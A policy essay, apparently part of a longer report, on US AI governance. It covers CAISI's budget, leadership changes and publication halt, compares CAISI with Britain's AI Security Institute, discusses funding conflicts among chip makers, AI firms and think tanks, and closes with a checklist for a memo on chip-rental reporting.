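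Reporting duties also carry risks. A regulator may collect documents that nobody reads, or a legislature may treat disclosure as sufficient. Governments should still adopt these duties even when the evidence for them is fairly weak, because they cost little, are easy to repeal and help settle the argument. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, which had no interagency review, needs stronger evidence or an early expiry date.

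### The government's own testing centre

Developers control access to unreleased models, so few outsiders can test them. In the United States this work falls to CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. The centre is short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research that year but capped the centre's share at $10 million (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*).

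Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, a smaller gap because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI as income. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute.

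CAISI may get more money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration asked for $28 million for fiscal year 2027, compared with $11 million, by the administration's count, for the year before. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would provide $20 million a year and write the centre's role into law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Kratsios told him that experts in testing AI are hard to recruit because private companies pay them much more.

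The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting as director.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Detailed findings about a model's hacking ability could help attackers, so the government has a reason to keep some of them secret. That doesn't justify withholding everything, because the centre could still publish its methods and overall conclusions. Congress began asking about the halt in August. The centre has continued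 to publish some guidance, including its November draft on measuring uplift, so the restriction seems to apply mainly to results for particular models.

The administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political advisers could soften findings to please the industry. Others think staff closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. The arrangement became less certain when Cairncross lost his job that month (Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*).

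The Anthropic case supports the argument that the centre was not closely enough involved in the decision. CAISI apparently tested the company's model days before the model went offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different impression when he pointed Congress to the centre's work. If the results were public, Congress could compare them with the order.

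The British institute is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Like CAISSI, it can't compel developers to cooperate, but it has kept producing results that outsiders can see. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The comparison is rough, because CAISSI may have reported weaknesses privately, but it suggests that money, steady staffing and permission to publish matter more than distance from the head of government.

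Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, and more money alone would not solve that problem. A test of an agent that books flights may check only whether the booking is correct and miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The centre would therefore need to examine every step the agent takes, which is more work than checking the final result.

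### Who pays for the research

Chip makers lose sales when governments restrict exports. The Boston Consulting Group study supported the position of the industry that paid for it, and ITIF, which projected heavy losses from decoupling, also takes money from technology companies. The funding doesn't make the projections wrong, but both studies modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market, which produces larger losses than narrower rules would. Nvidia also has direct access to decision-makers. Lau and colleagues report that the government allowed H200 sales after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as Commerce Secretary.

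AI companies fund research too, and Google and Microsoft donate to Washington think tanks such as Brookings and CNAS. Critics suspect the companies of favouring rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. A company may also gain from a policy it supports for good reasons. Anthropic backs strict chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of smuggling methods as "tall tales", but later prosecutions confirmed that smuggling was a real problem. Anthropic's interest was therefore a reason to check its claims, but not to reject them.

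The largest philanthropic funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to launch CSET in 2019 and has supported RAND, CNAS and Epoch AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Politico reported that Coefficient gave RAND more than $15 million in the year RAND helped with the executive order. Critics say such grants draw attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also note that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Supporters reply that a foundation does not sell chips and can pay for long studies that no company would fund.

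Agreement among think tanks is weaker evidence when they share a funder, so an official shouldn't treat the same conclusion from CNAS, RAND and Epoch AI as three independent findings. The official can check the reasoning instead. CNAS published the ranges behind its smuggling estimate, so a critic can change an assumption and recalculate the total, regardless of who paid for the study. A conclusion that goes against the funder's interest also deserves extra weight.

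Former officials are harder to assess because they often give advice in private. After David Sacks stepped down as White House adviser on AI, he persuaded President Trump to delay the 2026 executive order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Advisers outside government may have as much influence as officials, but they don't face the same ethics rules.

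### A checklist for a policy memo

A memo is most useful when an official can act on it without further research. The Federation of American Scientists partly achieves this in its proposal on Executive Order 14409, explaining which department would appoint the outside assessors and why the cost would be manageable. An official would also want to know how many of the 30 review days the extra step would take.

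Suppose a researcher wants BIS to find out whether Chinese companies avoid the remote-access rule by splitting their rentals between providers. The memo should answer six questions:

1. What is the decision, and when will someone make it? BIS must decide whether to revise the rule, and accepts comments until 19 January 2027.
2. Which law allows it? The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Secretary demand information and attach conditions to licences. The memo should admit that this power may not reach a foreign data centre that needs no licence.
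3. How would the measure work? Providers would report each rental of more than 100 H100-equivalents to a covered company. BIS would add up the rentals by parent company.
4. How large is the effect, and how uncertain is it? A company that rented just under the limit from each of two to ten providers could get 5 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or half to more than twice the EU's threshold. The upper figure is useful for a single training run only if the company can link the sites.
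5. What is the strongest objection? The reports would create a database of customers that spies would want to steal, and honest providers would do most of the paperwork. BIS could reduce both problems by collecting only the parent company's name, the number of chips and the dates.
6. What result would change the advice? If a six-month trial found that fewer than 5% of covered companies rented from more than one provider, BIS should drop the reports. The researcher should choose this figure before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.
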